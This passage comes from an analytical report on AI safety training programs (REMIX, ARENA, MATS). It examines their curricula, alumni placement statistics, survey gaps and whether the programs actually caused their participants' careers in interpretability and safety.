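One REMIX project studied sentences like this with a related technique called path patching. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2-small the words "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at which two digits it predicted next. Anything above 32 makes sense. Their score was the total probability the model gave to sensible years minus the total it gave to the others, and it averaged 81.7% over 10,000 such sentences.

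They proposed that a few attention heads pick out the 32 and pass it to four later layers, which then favor higher numbers. To test this, they ran the rest of the network as if the war had begun in 1701. A war that began in 1701 could have ended in nearly any year of the century, so most of the network was now pushing the model towards wrong answers, but the score fell only to 72.7%. Then they did the reverse, giving the false date to the parts they had identified and the true date to everything else. The score dropped to −36.6%, meaning the model now rated impossible years as more likely than possible ones. Its ability to choose a possible year evidently depended mostly on the parts they had identified.

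Before starting research like this, participants spent the first week learning to use Redwood's software and then reproducing Redwood's existing results. One set of results was about induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern it has seen before, such as a name that appears twice. Another was about a small model that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Redwood modeled this week on MLAB, its earlier bootcamp. When asked how likely they were to recommend MLAB, its second group of participants gave an average of 9.2 out of 10.

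### Papers and people

REMIX also contributed to a tool that automates some of this work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that starts at a network's output and works backwards. It replaces the signal along one connection at a time with the signal from a run on an altered sentence, and deletes the connection if the output hardly changes. On the sentences about wars, it kept 68 of GPT-2-small's roughly 32,000 connections, all of which Hanna's team had already found by hand. It was less reliable on some other tasks, where the results depended heavily on the settings.

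Conmy and colleagues wrote in their acknowledgements that the paper would not have been possible without REMIX. Four of the five did some of the work at Redwood, which does not establish that they took part in REMIX. Arthur Conmy had already co-written Redwood's study of the Bob and Alice sentences before the program began. The fifth, Stefan Heimersheim, who is now at Google DeepMind, has no recorded connection with Redwood.

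Neel Nanda was an outside adviser to several REMIX teams. He published a recording of one session, *Mech Interp Project Advising Call*, in which he talks with Tessa Barton and Kushal Jain about how GPT-2-small memorizes text.

| Person | Connection with REMIX | Later career |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Hanna | Participant | Doctoral research in Amsterdam; Anthropic fellow |
| Gabriel Wu | Participant | Internship at Redwood, then OpenAI |
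| Ollie Liu | Participant | Not established |
| Tessa Barton, Kushal Jain | Participants | Not established |
| Arthur Conmy | At Redwood; wrote a paper that REMIX made possible | MATS, Google DeepMind, then Anthropic |

No public record shows any REMIX participant going straight from the program to a lab's interpretability team. Hanna came closest. By May 2025, more than two years after REMIX, he was an Anthropic fellow and had built the circuit-tracing tool with Mateusz Piotrowski. He has since written a paper with Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic about how language models plan ahead. Both projects, like his work at REMIX, trace how parts of a network combine to produce an answer. But he was a doctoral student by the time the REMIX paper came out, and still describes himself as one, so his university has had far longer to train him than Redwood did.

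Conmy's case shows how easily REMIX could get too much credit. He lists his time at Redwood as 2022 to 2023, followed in 2023 by MATS and an internship at Conjecture. All three gave him a chance to learn or demonstrate interpretability research before he joined Google DeepMind, and REMIX was only part of his time at Redwood.

It is unclear whether Conmy still works on interpretability. On his website in June 2026, he described his job at Google DeepMind as post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, and referred to his interpretability work in the past tense. He has since moved to Anthropic, and MATS lists interpretability first among his areas there, so he may have returned to it.

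The table covers only a few of the 30 to 50 people Redwood Research expected to take part in REMIX. Redwood's web page on the program still describes its aims and methods but gives no results, and Redwood seems never to have published a follow-up on what participants did next. The table could be missing a dozen participants who now work on interpretability at labs.

### Doubts about the research

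Buck Shlegeris told applicants from the start that the research might not be very useful. He said Redwood had chosen behaviors that were unusually easy to explain, which he called "streetlight interpretability". He guessed that the results would be worthwhile, but saw strong reasons to be skeptical of that guess, so the decision to run REMIX depended partly on the value of training people and gaining experience with large projects.

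His doubts grew during the program. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt recalled that Redwood had applied causal scrubbing to various explanations people had proposed and found the scores unimpressive. Greenblatt, who worked on interpretability at Redwood, had also tried to explain how small language models choose between "is" and "was". He found many small rules of thumb, with corrections on top of them, that he could not summarize simply.

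Shlegeris remembers spending a week-long break in the program alone in the classroom, wondering whether mechanistic interpretability was worth the effort. He now thinks Redwood should have chosen to "not do interpretability, basically", and Greenblatt agrees.

By late 2023 Redwood's main interest was AI control, preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they are trying to. This undermined one of REMIX's aims. An organization that trains people can also hire them, as Redwood did after the first MLAB, but Redwood soon had little interpretability work to offer.

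Outside critics raised a different problem in 2023. They had heard that many REMIX projects failed in predictable ways because participants had too little research mentorship, and they asked whether it made sense to bring in so many junior people for a line of research that Redwood was about to drop. One of Redwood's advisers replied to their broader criticism of Redwood, objecting that their way of judging research would make any ambitious program look bad early on. He was mostly defending an earlier project, and his reply does not address the point about mentorship.

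A failed project can still teach people how to do research, so the weak results don't show that REMIX was poor training. The complaint about mentorship is more serious. Nanda wrote at the time that detailed feedback from a more experienced researcher is one of the best ways to improve. His MATS stream provides that feedback to about eight people at a time for three months. Redwood expected REMIX to train four to six times as many people for as little as a month, and Nanda's occasional calls with some of the teams can't have given them comparable feedback.

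### ARENA's eighth round

ARENA has published much more about its participants than REMIX has. Its eighth round ran in London from May 25 to June 26, 2026. ARENA received 571 applications, gave applicants a coding test, interviewed some of them and accepted 35. Eight of those accepted could not attend and one left partway through, so 26 finished.

The interpretability week covers older and newer techniques. Participants build a transformer and study induction heads and the Bob and Alice circuit. They also learn about sparse autoencoders, linear probes (simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's internal activity) and attribution graphs, which map the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Some participants got through only about half of the material, but it was still the most popular week, and nine of the 26 named it their favorite part of the course.

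ARENA asked participants to rate their skills out of 10 before the course and on its last day. It also asked how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone.

| Subject | Rating before | Rating after | Estimated time to learn it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 weeks |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
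| Evaluations of language models | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |

(Elsewhere in the same report, ARENA gives the final interpretability rating as 6.3.) Participants rated themselves higher on specific tasks. Their confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9, and 16 gave themselves full marks for building a simple transformer from scratch.

These ratings show that people felt much more capable after a week of interpretability, but nobody outside the course tested their skills. When ARENA asked them to look back at their first ratings, most thought those ratings were about right. A sizable minority said they had underestimated themselves, so that group learned less than the change in their ratings suggests.

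The time estimates are more useful for judging what the course added. The four estimates total 9.6 weeks for material that ARENA taught in four weeks, so the course saved participants about five and a half weeks. In interpretability it saved them 1.4 weeks, which is a very small head start for someone beginning a research career.

But the estimates assume that people would have studied the material alone. One participant said that ARENA's main benefit was that it "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed. Another doubted that they would have learned even a tenth of the material by themselves. Without ARENA, people like these might have learned no interpretability at all.

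The estimated time to learn interpretability on one's own also fell, from 3.5 weeks in ARENA's sixth round to 3.2 in its seventh. AI assistants may have made it easier to study without a teacher, or the latest participants may have been faster learners, since 12 of the 26 had doctorates or were working on them. If better AI assistants are the cause, the estimates will probably keep falling, and more of the course's value will come from motivation and contacts.

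### Jobs after ARENA

At the end of ARENA's eighth round, six participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety that would start within four months. All six had secured those jobs before the course began, so the course didn't get them hired, though it may help them do the work better.

Six others were in hiring processes. Two of these processes came about because the participants were at ARENA or in the London office it shares with other AI safety groups. ARENA calls these two counterfactual placements, which is premature because neither person had been offered a job. Eight more participants were applying for jobs, five planned to apply later, and one didn't intend to work in AI safety. ARENA does not say how many of the 26 were interested in interpretability or in working for a lab.

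The course raised participants' confidence that AI safety was the right field for them from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10, compared with a rise of 0.4 in the seventh round. Between the two rounds, the number of applicants grew by about half, from around 370, while the number of participants fell from 29 to 26. Because ARENA can now be more selective, its alumni should be more successful even if the teaching doesn't improve.

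A survey on the last day can't show who eventually joins a lab. ARENA expects to learn more as participants hear back from employers, but its impact report has no systematic follow-up of earlier rounds. The report mentions that Liza Tennant, who attended the fifth round, now works at Google DeepMind. She came back to speak during the week on reinforcement learning, so she may well not work on interpretability.

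### What ARENA took from Redwood

Redwood may have trained more people indirectly, through ARENA, than in its own courses. ARENA adapted part of its curriculum from Redwood's MLAB and kept much of its format. Redwood's REMIX curriculum had similar origins, and at least one person, Chris MacLeod, worked on both MLAB and REMIX, according to FAR.AI's profile *Chris MacLeod*.

The course also includes some of Redwood's research. In June 2026, ARENA's participants were still studying induction heads and the Bob and Alice circuit, which Redwood had taught in the first week of REMIX three and a half years earlier. This research has become standard teaching material, though Shlegeris and Greenblatt may regret that Redwood did it. Redwood's influence is clearest in these older topics. Its share of the curriculum is presumably shrinking, since the material on attribution graphs is new and ARENA has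 recently added a chapter on alignment science.

ARENA puts its exercises online, and people use them far beyond its cohorts of about 30. Someone who worked through them at home and then applied to a lab would not appear in any list of ARENA's or Redwood's alumni. This makes the effect of the material very hard to measure, but it could easily be larger than the effect of the courses. A lab that hires self-taught people, as Anthropic said it would when it advertised its residency, benefits from good free exercises even if it doesn't know where they came from.

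### Callum McDougall

Callum McDougall is the only author of Google DeepMind's 2025 interpretability strategy statement connected with ARENA. He founded the program, so he is not an example of a participant who went on to work at a lab. If only people who attended a program count as alumni, three of the statement's eight authors qualify instead of four, and all three came from MATS.

ARENA could still have helped his career. Writing exercises on a subject and answering questions about them requires a thorough understanding of it, and the work is public, so employers can look at it. But McDougall was also publishing research. Conmy lists a 2023 paper about a single attention head, with McDougall, Conmy and Cody Rushing as joint first authors. The other two authors were Nanda, who now leads the team McDougall later joined, and Tom McGrath, one of its founders. Working with them may have helped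 his career more than ARENA did.

He has continued to contribute to ARENA since joining Google DeepMind. For the eighth round he wrote the new chapter on alignment science, gave a talk in the interpretability week and worked as a teaching assistant. Conmy, then still at Google DeepMind, spoke in the same week. Participants therefore had a few hours with two people from a company that hires interpretability researchers, whereas MATS fellows get three months of such contact.

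### Preparation for fellowships

In the two careers that can be traced, the researcher gained more experience between the short course and the lab. Hanna did years of doctoral research before his Anthropic fellowship, and Wu had an internship at Redwood before he went to OpenAI. These are only two cases, but they fit what employers told MATS they look for. Hardly anyone finishes a month-long course with a substantial paper or a reference from someone who has watched them do research for long, whereas a fellowship can provide both.

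A course can help someone get a fellowship. Applicants to Nanda's MATS stream must complete a short interpretability project, and those who have just learned to find circuits and train probes can spend most of their time on the problem instead of first learning the tools. ARENA also invites staff from MATS and Apollo to give careers talks during its final week, and some of its alumni have gone on to MATS.

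However, fellowships don't always require a course, since Nanda has accepted fellows with very little interpretability experience. People also don't always take a course before a fellowship. Eight of the 26 participants in ARENA's eighth round already worked in AI safety or had been in a fellowship, and ARENA says some of them had only recently finished another program. They were using the course to fill gaps in their technical skills.

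REMIX and ARENA therefore seem to have supplied few lab researchers directly, and probably did more to prepare people for fellowships and independent study. This conclusion is firmer for ARENA, whose latest participants had no new job offers when they left, because no one has publicly traced most REMIX participants. Several REMIX participants already had serious research experience when the program began, and a month of practice with Redwood's tools might have been all they needed to start publishing on interpretability.

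## What alumni tracking shows and where it falls short

MATS has tracked its participants more closely than Redwood tracked those of REMIX. It has surveyed its alumni, interviewed some who stayed for the extension, and published several figures for the share who now work in AI safety. Christopher Clay separately collected the public profiles of several hundred people from MATS and eight other fellowships. Neither MATS nor Clay has published how many alumni work on labs' interpretability teams, but their figures show how much a placement rate depends on which people and jobs it includes.

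### MATS's 2024 survey

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed participants in its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people completed the survey, or 46% of the total, which implies about 157 participants. Of the respondents, 49% (about 35 people) said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% (about 21) said they were doing alignment research independently.

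The 49% describes only those who replied. The other 85 could have been doing anything, and the two extreme assumptions about them give the limits for the whole group:

- If none of the 85 worked or interned on alignment or control, the share was 35 ÷ 157, or 22%.
- If all of them did, it was (35 + 85) ÷ 157, or 76%.

The range is 54 percentage points wide because 54% of the alumni did not reply, and narrowing it requires a guess about them. If between a quarter and three fifths of these 85 people worked on alignment or control, the share for all alumni was between 36% and 55%. People who have left a field are usually less inclined to answer a survey about it, so the true figure was probably below 49%. But some less enthusiastic alumni did reply, including one who called MATS a slightly negative experience overall and a postdoctoral researcher who thought about alignment only in their spare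 time.

Missing answers matter even more when the job is rare. If three respondents had been on a lab's interpretability team, the same calculation would put the share for all alumni between 2% and 56%, too wide a range to be useful. Team sizes give a better upper limit. The teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had about 33 members in 2025, so at most 21% of the 157 alumni could have been on them then. The real share must have been far lower, since several members are known to have come by other routes.

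MATS's alignment category is also much broader than interpretability. One respondent, for example, was about to join Anthropic to work under Evan Hubinger on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior. When a reader asked how many alumni worked at labs, MATS said that people on the labs' safety teams had generally chosen the alignment category, but it gave no separate number for them. Many respondents who planned to continue in research were interested in mechanistic interpretability, but MATS did not count them either.

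The survey's questions about hiring are of limited use. Since MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. That makes at most about 25 people, fewer than the 35 who worked or interned on alignment or control. Interns, founders and people who got work without a formal application could account for the difference. Many respondents still wanted career help, since 39% said they would benefit from job recommendations.

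Even if everyone in the surveyed cohorts had replied, the survey would have missed some people who became lab researchers later, such as Bilal Chughtai and probably Wes Gurnee.

### Fellows who stayed for the extension

The extension to MATS's winter 2023–24 program had 36 fellows and ended in July 2024. About five months later, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of them. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, and three (17%) had no job. Because these results cover only half the fellows, the share of all 36 who worked full-time on AI safety could have been anything from 31% to 81%.

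Few of these people were on anyone's payroll. Six of the 18 were doing independent research, four were studying for a doctorate, and one worked at a technical safety organization. (Elsewhere in the same report, MATS puts the share at established organizations at about 17%, which would be three people.)

Most of the fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person got a technical job at a lab, but not in safety. This discouraging result is the most direct evidence MATS has published on whether its fellows get the lab jobs they want. At the end of the main program, mentors had judged that about 23 of the 56 fellows they assessed (41%) could get an offer from a lab's safety team.

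The mentors may have judged the fellows' ability correctly but still been wrong about whether they would get jobs, because a lab with few vacancies turns away people it would otherwise hire. Fellows also worried about experience, and some noted that top labs asked for three to five years of software or machine learning engineering, which a fellowship can't provide. Five months is also a short time in which to judge a career.

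The result may not hold for later cohorts. MATS considered the three jobless alumni partly its own failure and planned more career coaching and better preparation for job applications. It hasn't published a similar follow-up of a more recent extension, so it is unclear whether this worked.

### An implausible analysis of the 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. An analysis of the survey, posted online with no clear publisher, reports 123 respondents and breaks down 106 of them by their most recent cohort. The combined figures in its table imply that about 81% of the 106 worked at a frontier lab.

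That can't be right. The table places all 18 respondents from the extension after the summer 2025 program at frontier labs, although the extension had barely begun when MATS ran the survey. It also places about 95% of the 106 respondents at AI safety organizations. Both columns can be correct only if at least three quarters of the respondents appear in both, which would mean the analyst counted some labs as safety organizations too. The summary under the table also gives a lower range for safety organizations than the table does.

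The analyst counted blank answers as "no", which would lower the percentages, so missing answers don't explain the high figure. An error in classifying the employers is more likely. Respondents also chose whether to take part, and the analyst warns that they were mostly engaged and successful alumni. None of the percentages can be used as even a rough placement rate. The underlying answers could still be useful if MATS published them with a sound classification of employers. Ryan Kidd has said that MATS is working on an updated impact analysis.

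### From 80% to 75%

The figure that MATS uses in its advertising has changed less than the description of what it measures.

| Published | Figure | Whose jobs | Kind of work | People MATS had trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 80% | Alumni who finished before 2025 | AI safety and security | More than 450 |
| Before January 18, 2026, in one advertisement | About 80% | Alumni, with no cutoff | AI safety and security | 446 |
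| Before January 18, 2026, in another advertisement | 80% | Alumni who finished before 2025 | AI safety and security | More than 450 |
| 2026, before September | 80% | Alumni, with no cutoff | AI alignment, transparency and security | More than 527 |
| September 2026 | 75% | Alumni, with no cutoff | AI alignment, transparency and security | 631 |
| October 2026 | 75% | Alumni from before 2026 | AI alignment, transparency and security | Not given |

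MATS used the 2025 cutoff when it advertised its ninth program. When it advertised the summer 2026 program, it left out the cutoff on the Effective Altruism Forum but kept it in a message to a language research mailing list. The two summer 2026 statements can't both be exact unless the newest alumni had the same rate as the older ones. The omission was probably just careless.

The same thing happened in 2026. An early version of the MATS website applied the 80% figure to alumni in general. In September, MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lowered the figure to 75%, and a month later MATS specified that it referred to alumni from before 2026. The September figure appeared beside the total of 631 participants, so a reader who multiplied the two would have counted about 473 people. Three quarters of the roughly 446 people who had taken part before 2026 is about 335, nearly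 140 fewer.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that placement figures can differ between one program's pages, probably because programs update their evidence over time. That explanation is reasonable, but a donor or applicant comparing programs can't easily tell which version of the figures each program is using.

The fall to 75% could come entirely from the newest group, with no older alumni leaving the field. About 350 people had finished before 2025, and 80% of them is 280. If all 280 stayed, the total of 335 implied by the later figure would include 55 of the roughly 96 people who took part in 2025, or 57%. Recent fellows have had less time to find a job, and 75 of the 98 in one 2025 cohort went on to the extension, which MATS may or may not count as working in the field. The 57% is a rough estimate because it is calculated from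 rounded percentages.

MATS also changed its description of the work from "AI safety and security" to "AI alignment, transparency and security", and it does not define either phrase. If the newer phrase excludes some governance jobs, the figure could have fallen without anyone changing jobs.

The 80% is better compared with the 78% of respondents to the 2024 survey who worked on alignment, either for an organization or independently, than with the survey's 49%. If the 80% also includes independent researchers, hardly anything had changed, although comparing it with the 49% would suggest that MATS alumni had become much more employable.

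MATS probably got the later figures by looking up each alumnus's job. In 2024 it said it was doing this because its survey data was incomplete and the information was usually public. This method should miss fewer people than a survey with a 46% response rate. But MATS does not explain how it treats alumni it can't find. The percentage would be higher if it left them out than if it counted them as having left the field.

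The most useful number for lab teams in these advertisements is that more than 200 of the alumni who finished before 2025 worked at organizations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood, METR and Apollo. MATS gave no breakdown, so an interpretability researcher at Anthropic would count the same as a RAND analyst who has never done interpretability research.

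### Clay's 647 profiles

In 2025 Clay analyzed 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had done one of nine fellowships. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* calls this the largest alumni dataset in the field. MATS supplied 218 of the profiles, more than any other program. Several of the other fellowships, such as those run by GovAI and the Talos Network, prepare people mainly for AI governance.

Clay estimated that the dataset included a third to a half of all alumni. For MATS, the share would be 49% (218 of 446). The missing alumni may differ from the rest in ways that could bias the results in either direction. People who have left AI safety have less reason to mention a fellowship on their profiles, and leaving them out would make the programs look too successful. Senior researchers might remove the fellowship to get fewer unsolicited messages, in which case the dataset would miss some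 of the people most likely to have lab jobs.

Clay estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. This is close to the figure MATS was advertising at the time, but it covers all nine fellowships, not MATS alone. Clay also used AI tools to extract the data, judged by eye whether each job belonged to AI safety, without a formal definition, and described the result as a rough indication. These limits weaken the agreement as evidence, but it is still a useful check by someone with no stake in MATS's advertising, and it makes it unlikely that MATS's own figure was far off.

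The dataset has better information on how people move between programs. Of the 218 MATS alumni, 45 (21%) had done at least one other fellowship. Thirty-three had done one before MATS and 15 had done one after, so at least three had done fellowships both before and after. This fits the idea that MATS usually comes late in a person's training, but most fellows had not done a series of other fellowships first, or at least did not list them.

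Clay found 13 direct links between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. Those last seven represent about 3% of the MATS profiles. If the alumni Clay missed resembled those in the dataset, the true number of links between MATS and ARENA would be about 14. It is probably higher because, as Clay pointed out, people are less likely to list a program once they have done a more competitive one.

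People also move between ARENA and MATS in both directions, and Clay did not publish a separate count for each. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey said they gained machine learning skills at ARENA after MATS, and wished they had done MATS later as a result. Some of the seven may also have attended MATS first, so the count doesn't measure how many people ARENA prepared for MATS.

Clay did not sample alumni of ARENA or REMIX, so the two programs appear in the dataset only when someone from one of the nine fellowships mentioned them. The dataset would miss a person who took ARENA's course and went straight to a lab, or a REMIX participant who went on to a doctorate. ARENA's and Redwood's own publications don't fill this gap.

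Clay suggested that the dataset might show which fellowships lead to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but had not yet answered that question. Even a careful answer would rest on a handful of people. Eight MATS alumni appear on the four author lists from the two labs. The dataset covers half of MATS's alumni, so it probably includes about four of them, and some had not yet joined a lab when Clay collected the profiles.

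### Jobs outside safety

Some alumni go on to work that makes AI systems more capable rather than safer. Some donors fear that they are training staff for AI development they want to slow. This also makes a count of alumni at labs harder to interpret, because it includes people who train new models at Anthropic along with those on its interpretability team.

Three published figures for this kind of work look very different:

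| Figure | Population | What counts | Safety jobs per other job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 72 respondents from MATS's first four programs, 2024 | Choosing "working/interning on AI capabilities" | About 35 |
| 4.5% | 647 profiles from nine fellowships, 2025 | A job at a frontier lab, but not explicitly on a safety team | About 18 |
| 1 in 9 of the two groups combined | MATS alumni, 2026 | Capabilities jobs, not further defined | 8 |

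The 1.4% figure represents one person. MATS first reported 7%, or five people, but two of them had not finished the program in the period the survey covered. Two of the remaining three replied only in September 2024, after MATS had closed the data for its statistics. Including them would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS objected that this would be misleading because it had also left out other late replies. The objection is fair, but a result that nearly triples with two more replies can't support any firm conclusion about how rare such jobs are.

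The three people's own descriptions of their work show how loose the category is. MATS reports that one was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which trains new models from raw data. Another described the job as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The third was at an incubator, working on startups meant to improve AI safety. Clay's definition would include the first person, might include the second, and would exclude the third, who didn't work at a frontier lab.

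Clay's 4.5%, about 30 people, includes everyone who works at a frontier lab outside the safety teams. That could include lawyers and policy analysts, but it excludes engineers building more capable models at smaller companies. Including governance fellowships probably lowers the percentage, since frontier labs hire far more engineers than governance specialists. If all 30 had come from MATS, they would make up about 14% of its 218 profiles.

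Kidd gave the highest figure in a discussion below Asya Bergal's article *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Others there had used the 1.4% figure to argue that the programs sent very few people into capabilities work. Kidd replied that MATS's long-term career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. At that ratio, if 75% of alumni work in safety, about 9% work in capabilities.

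Kidd's ratio and Clay's percentage can both be right, because 9% is well within the range that Clay's data allows for MATS. The gap between Kidd's ratio and the survey is harder to explain, but it could have several causes. Alumni who had moved to capabilities work may have been less willing to answer a survey from a safety program. Later cohorts may have taken capabilities jobs more often, and some people from the early cohorts have surely changed jobs since 2024. Kidd's figure is probably the best of the three guides to MATS today, because it is the most recent and comes from records of careers over time, though MATS has not published those records.

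Kidd doesn't think the ratio makes the program harmful. In the same reply, he estimated that one additional safety researcher could offset about 100 additional capabilities researchers, though he thought ten was also reasonable. Others in the discussion objected that some work labeled as safety may speed up dangerous development, in which case the ratio is the wrong measure.

Kidd made a similar point about the labels in the Cognitive Revolution episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, where he said that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was training models with human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety and which then made chatbots useful enough to sell. Arthur Conmy's post-training job at Google DeepMind is hard to label for the same reason, because such work can make a model safer, more useful or both. Two careful people could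 classify it differently, and because MATS has only a few dozen alumni in capabilities jobs, a few such decisions would noticeably change the ratio.

### What the records leave out

The most serious gap is the lack of team names. MATS's list of employers and Clay's job categories can show that someone works at Anthropic, or on safety, but they don't identify who works on interpretability. MATS could probably fix this quickly for its own alumni, since it already looks up their jobs. It would still need to decide how to classify people whose profiles say only "member of technical staff", a title Anthropic uses for many kinds of work.

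Dates are missing too. Measuring how often fellows join a lab team requires knowing when each person finished a program, joined the team and left it. Otherwise a cohort that finished three years ago will look better than one that finished last summer, even if both are doing equally well. Conmy would appear at Google DeepMind in one year's count and at Anthropic in the next, so adding the two counts would turn one person into two placements.

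MATS also doesn't report how many fellows already worked in the field before the fellowship, so its 75% includes anyone who did. There may be few such people, but they include Conmy and Josh Engels, who both reached lab teams. By contrast, the organizers of an early online course on AI alignment estimated from application forms that 18 of 342 participants, or 5%, already worked on AI safety when they were admitted.

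Programs also share alumni. The counts for Clay's nine fellowships add up to 665, 18 more than the 647 profiles, probably because some people appear under two programs. Clay could correct the total because all the profiles were in one dataset, but nobody can do this with figures that programs publish separately. For example, anyone adding MATS's alumni to Anthropic's former fellows would count Mateusz Piotrowski and Anna Soligo twice.

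Even with complete job histories, counting interpretability researchers would require a stable definition of interpretability. Google DeepMind's team announced a more pragmatic approach in December 2025, so a researcher who spends most of the week testing a model's behavior might now count as an interpretability researcher there but not at Apollo, where the same work goes by another name. The label also covers researchers who pursue the older ambition of understanding networks completely. In the January 2026 interview, Kidd said there was still plenty of room for that ambition, because AI assistants might one day do decades of such work in much less time.

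The number of fellows who work on interpretability is uncertain for the same reason. At the end of MATS's winter 2023–24 program, 52% of the fellows' presentations featured interpretability. Two years later, Kidd put the share of the cohort working on it at about 26%. Fellows may have moved to other subjects, MATS may have added more places in those subjects, or the label may have narrowed. A presentation can also feature interpretability without being mainly about it. Applying 52% instead of 26% to everyone MATS had trained by then would raise the estimated number who worked on interpretability from 116 to 232 and halve any placement rate based on it.

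Kidd has said that Coefficient Giving carried out several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact and never published them. They might contain some of the missing information, such as team names and dates, but the funder may have been more interested in whether to renew a grant than in who works on interpretability.

Another approach is to ask people in the field which programs they attended. Coefficient Giving did something similar in 2023, when it surveyed 329 people about what had influenced their careers. But in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Bergal acknowledges that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do this kind of training. Respondents also knew that a funder of such programs was asking. The answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when MATS and REMIX had just begun, and the published results don't separate lab employees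 from everyone else.

The same approach would work much better on the lab teams. They are small enough that one person at each company could ask everyone in an afternoon which programs they had attended and when. The answers would fill in most of the unknown routes in the author lists, including for people who took a short course and never mentioned it on a profile. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a count of the program alumni on its team.

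## Would the same people have been hired anyway?

A complete list of the alumni on each lab team would not show how many got their jobs because of a program. Nobody can observe what Josh Engels, for example, would have done if he had stayed at MIT. An evaluator can only compare people who attended a program with people who didn't, and selection effects can make that comparison very misleading.

### How a useless program can look successful

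Suppose 1,000 people apply to a fellowship with 50 places. One hundred are strong applicants, each with a 60% chance of getting an AI safety job within two years, whether or not they attend. The other 900 each have a 5% chance. The fellowship admits 50 of the strong applicants, teaches them nothing and does nothing for their reputations.

About 30 of the 50 fellows (60%) will get jobs. About 75 of the 950 rejected applicants (8%) will too, including 30 of the strong ones and 45 of the others. The fellows' placement rate is more than seven times as high, although the fellowship had no effect. An evaluator would discover this only by comparing the fellows with the 50 strong applicants who were rejected, 60% of whom also get jobs.

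Suppose a second fellowship admits 50 of the weaker applicants and raises their chances of being hired from 5% to 25%. Its placement rate is 25%, compared with 60% for the first fellowship, but it has added ten people to the field and the first has added none, so a donor who chose by placement rate would fund the program that added no one.

*Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026), part of an unsigned analysis apparently by someone with access to MATS's internal data, contains a milder example. Among summer 2024 fellows, 26 of the 42 who left after the main program (62%) had published something, compared with 31 of the 33 who stayed for the extension (94%). The extension gave people more time to finish a paper, but MATS had also chosen who could stay, so the gap of 32 percentage points reflects both.

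The program itself is much harder to get into. In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied, 804 reached the final stage and 126 (5.7%) received offers, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), from the same analysis. A reference from someone at an AI safety organization improved an applicant's chances more than any other type of reference. Some successful applicants therefore already had the kind of reference that a fellowship is supposed to provide.

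### What alumni credit MATS with

The easiest way to estimate a program's effect is to ask the people who attended. In its 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni who had got past a first round of job interviews whether the program had helped. Only 8% said it had contributed nothing to their progress, while 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills and 38% said it had given them career capital that an employer could easily recognize. If these percentages describe the 39 or so respondents who had got that far, they represent about 3, 19 and 15 people.

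One respondent wrote that the skills and workshop paper from MATS had led directly to a job in alignment. Another thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their machine learning job, and weaker engineering skills are a disadvantage for someone who wants to join a lab team that needs engineers.

Respondents gave MATS even more credit for their publications: 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. This figure is hard to interpret because MATS combined the two answers. MATS was responsible for about 20% of the publications if all of these respondents meant a one-in-four chance, and nearly 60% if they all meant three in four. The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, and without MATS the same people might have written different posts or papers. Even if a fellow's paper depended on MATS, the fellow might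 have had the same career without it.

MATS's 2025 alumni survey asked how the program had helped. Thirty-two people mentioned skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The number who mentioned references is surprisingly low, given that the employers MATS interviewed that year relied heavily on them. Alumni may not know what persuaded an employer, since they don't hear what their mentor tells a hiring manager.

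MATS also asked fellows at the start of the winter 2023–24 program, which avoids some hindsight bias, what they would most likely have done that winter if MATS did not exist. The most common answer, at 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% expected to do such research with a mentor. So more than a third expected to do alignment research anyway, and for them MATS mainly changed the conditions under which they did it, at least that winter. Another 21% expected to work at a technology company outside alignment.

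### Conversion and acceleration

A program can convert people who would never otherwise have entered the field, or accelerate people who would have entered it anyway. The best-known attempt to measure conversion is Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. The camp's organizers commissioned it, and Arb's directors had attended the camp, but Sam Holton, who led the work, investigated independently.

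Holton looked up 101 participants from three online camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something since, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. After he excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, eight remained, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers had plausibly changed direction. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If the camp changed nothing for the people who didn't reply, the rate among all 249 participants was 1.6%. Holton was 70% confident that a future camp would turn 5–10% of its participants into new researchers. At the camp's proposed budgets, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000.

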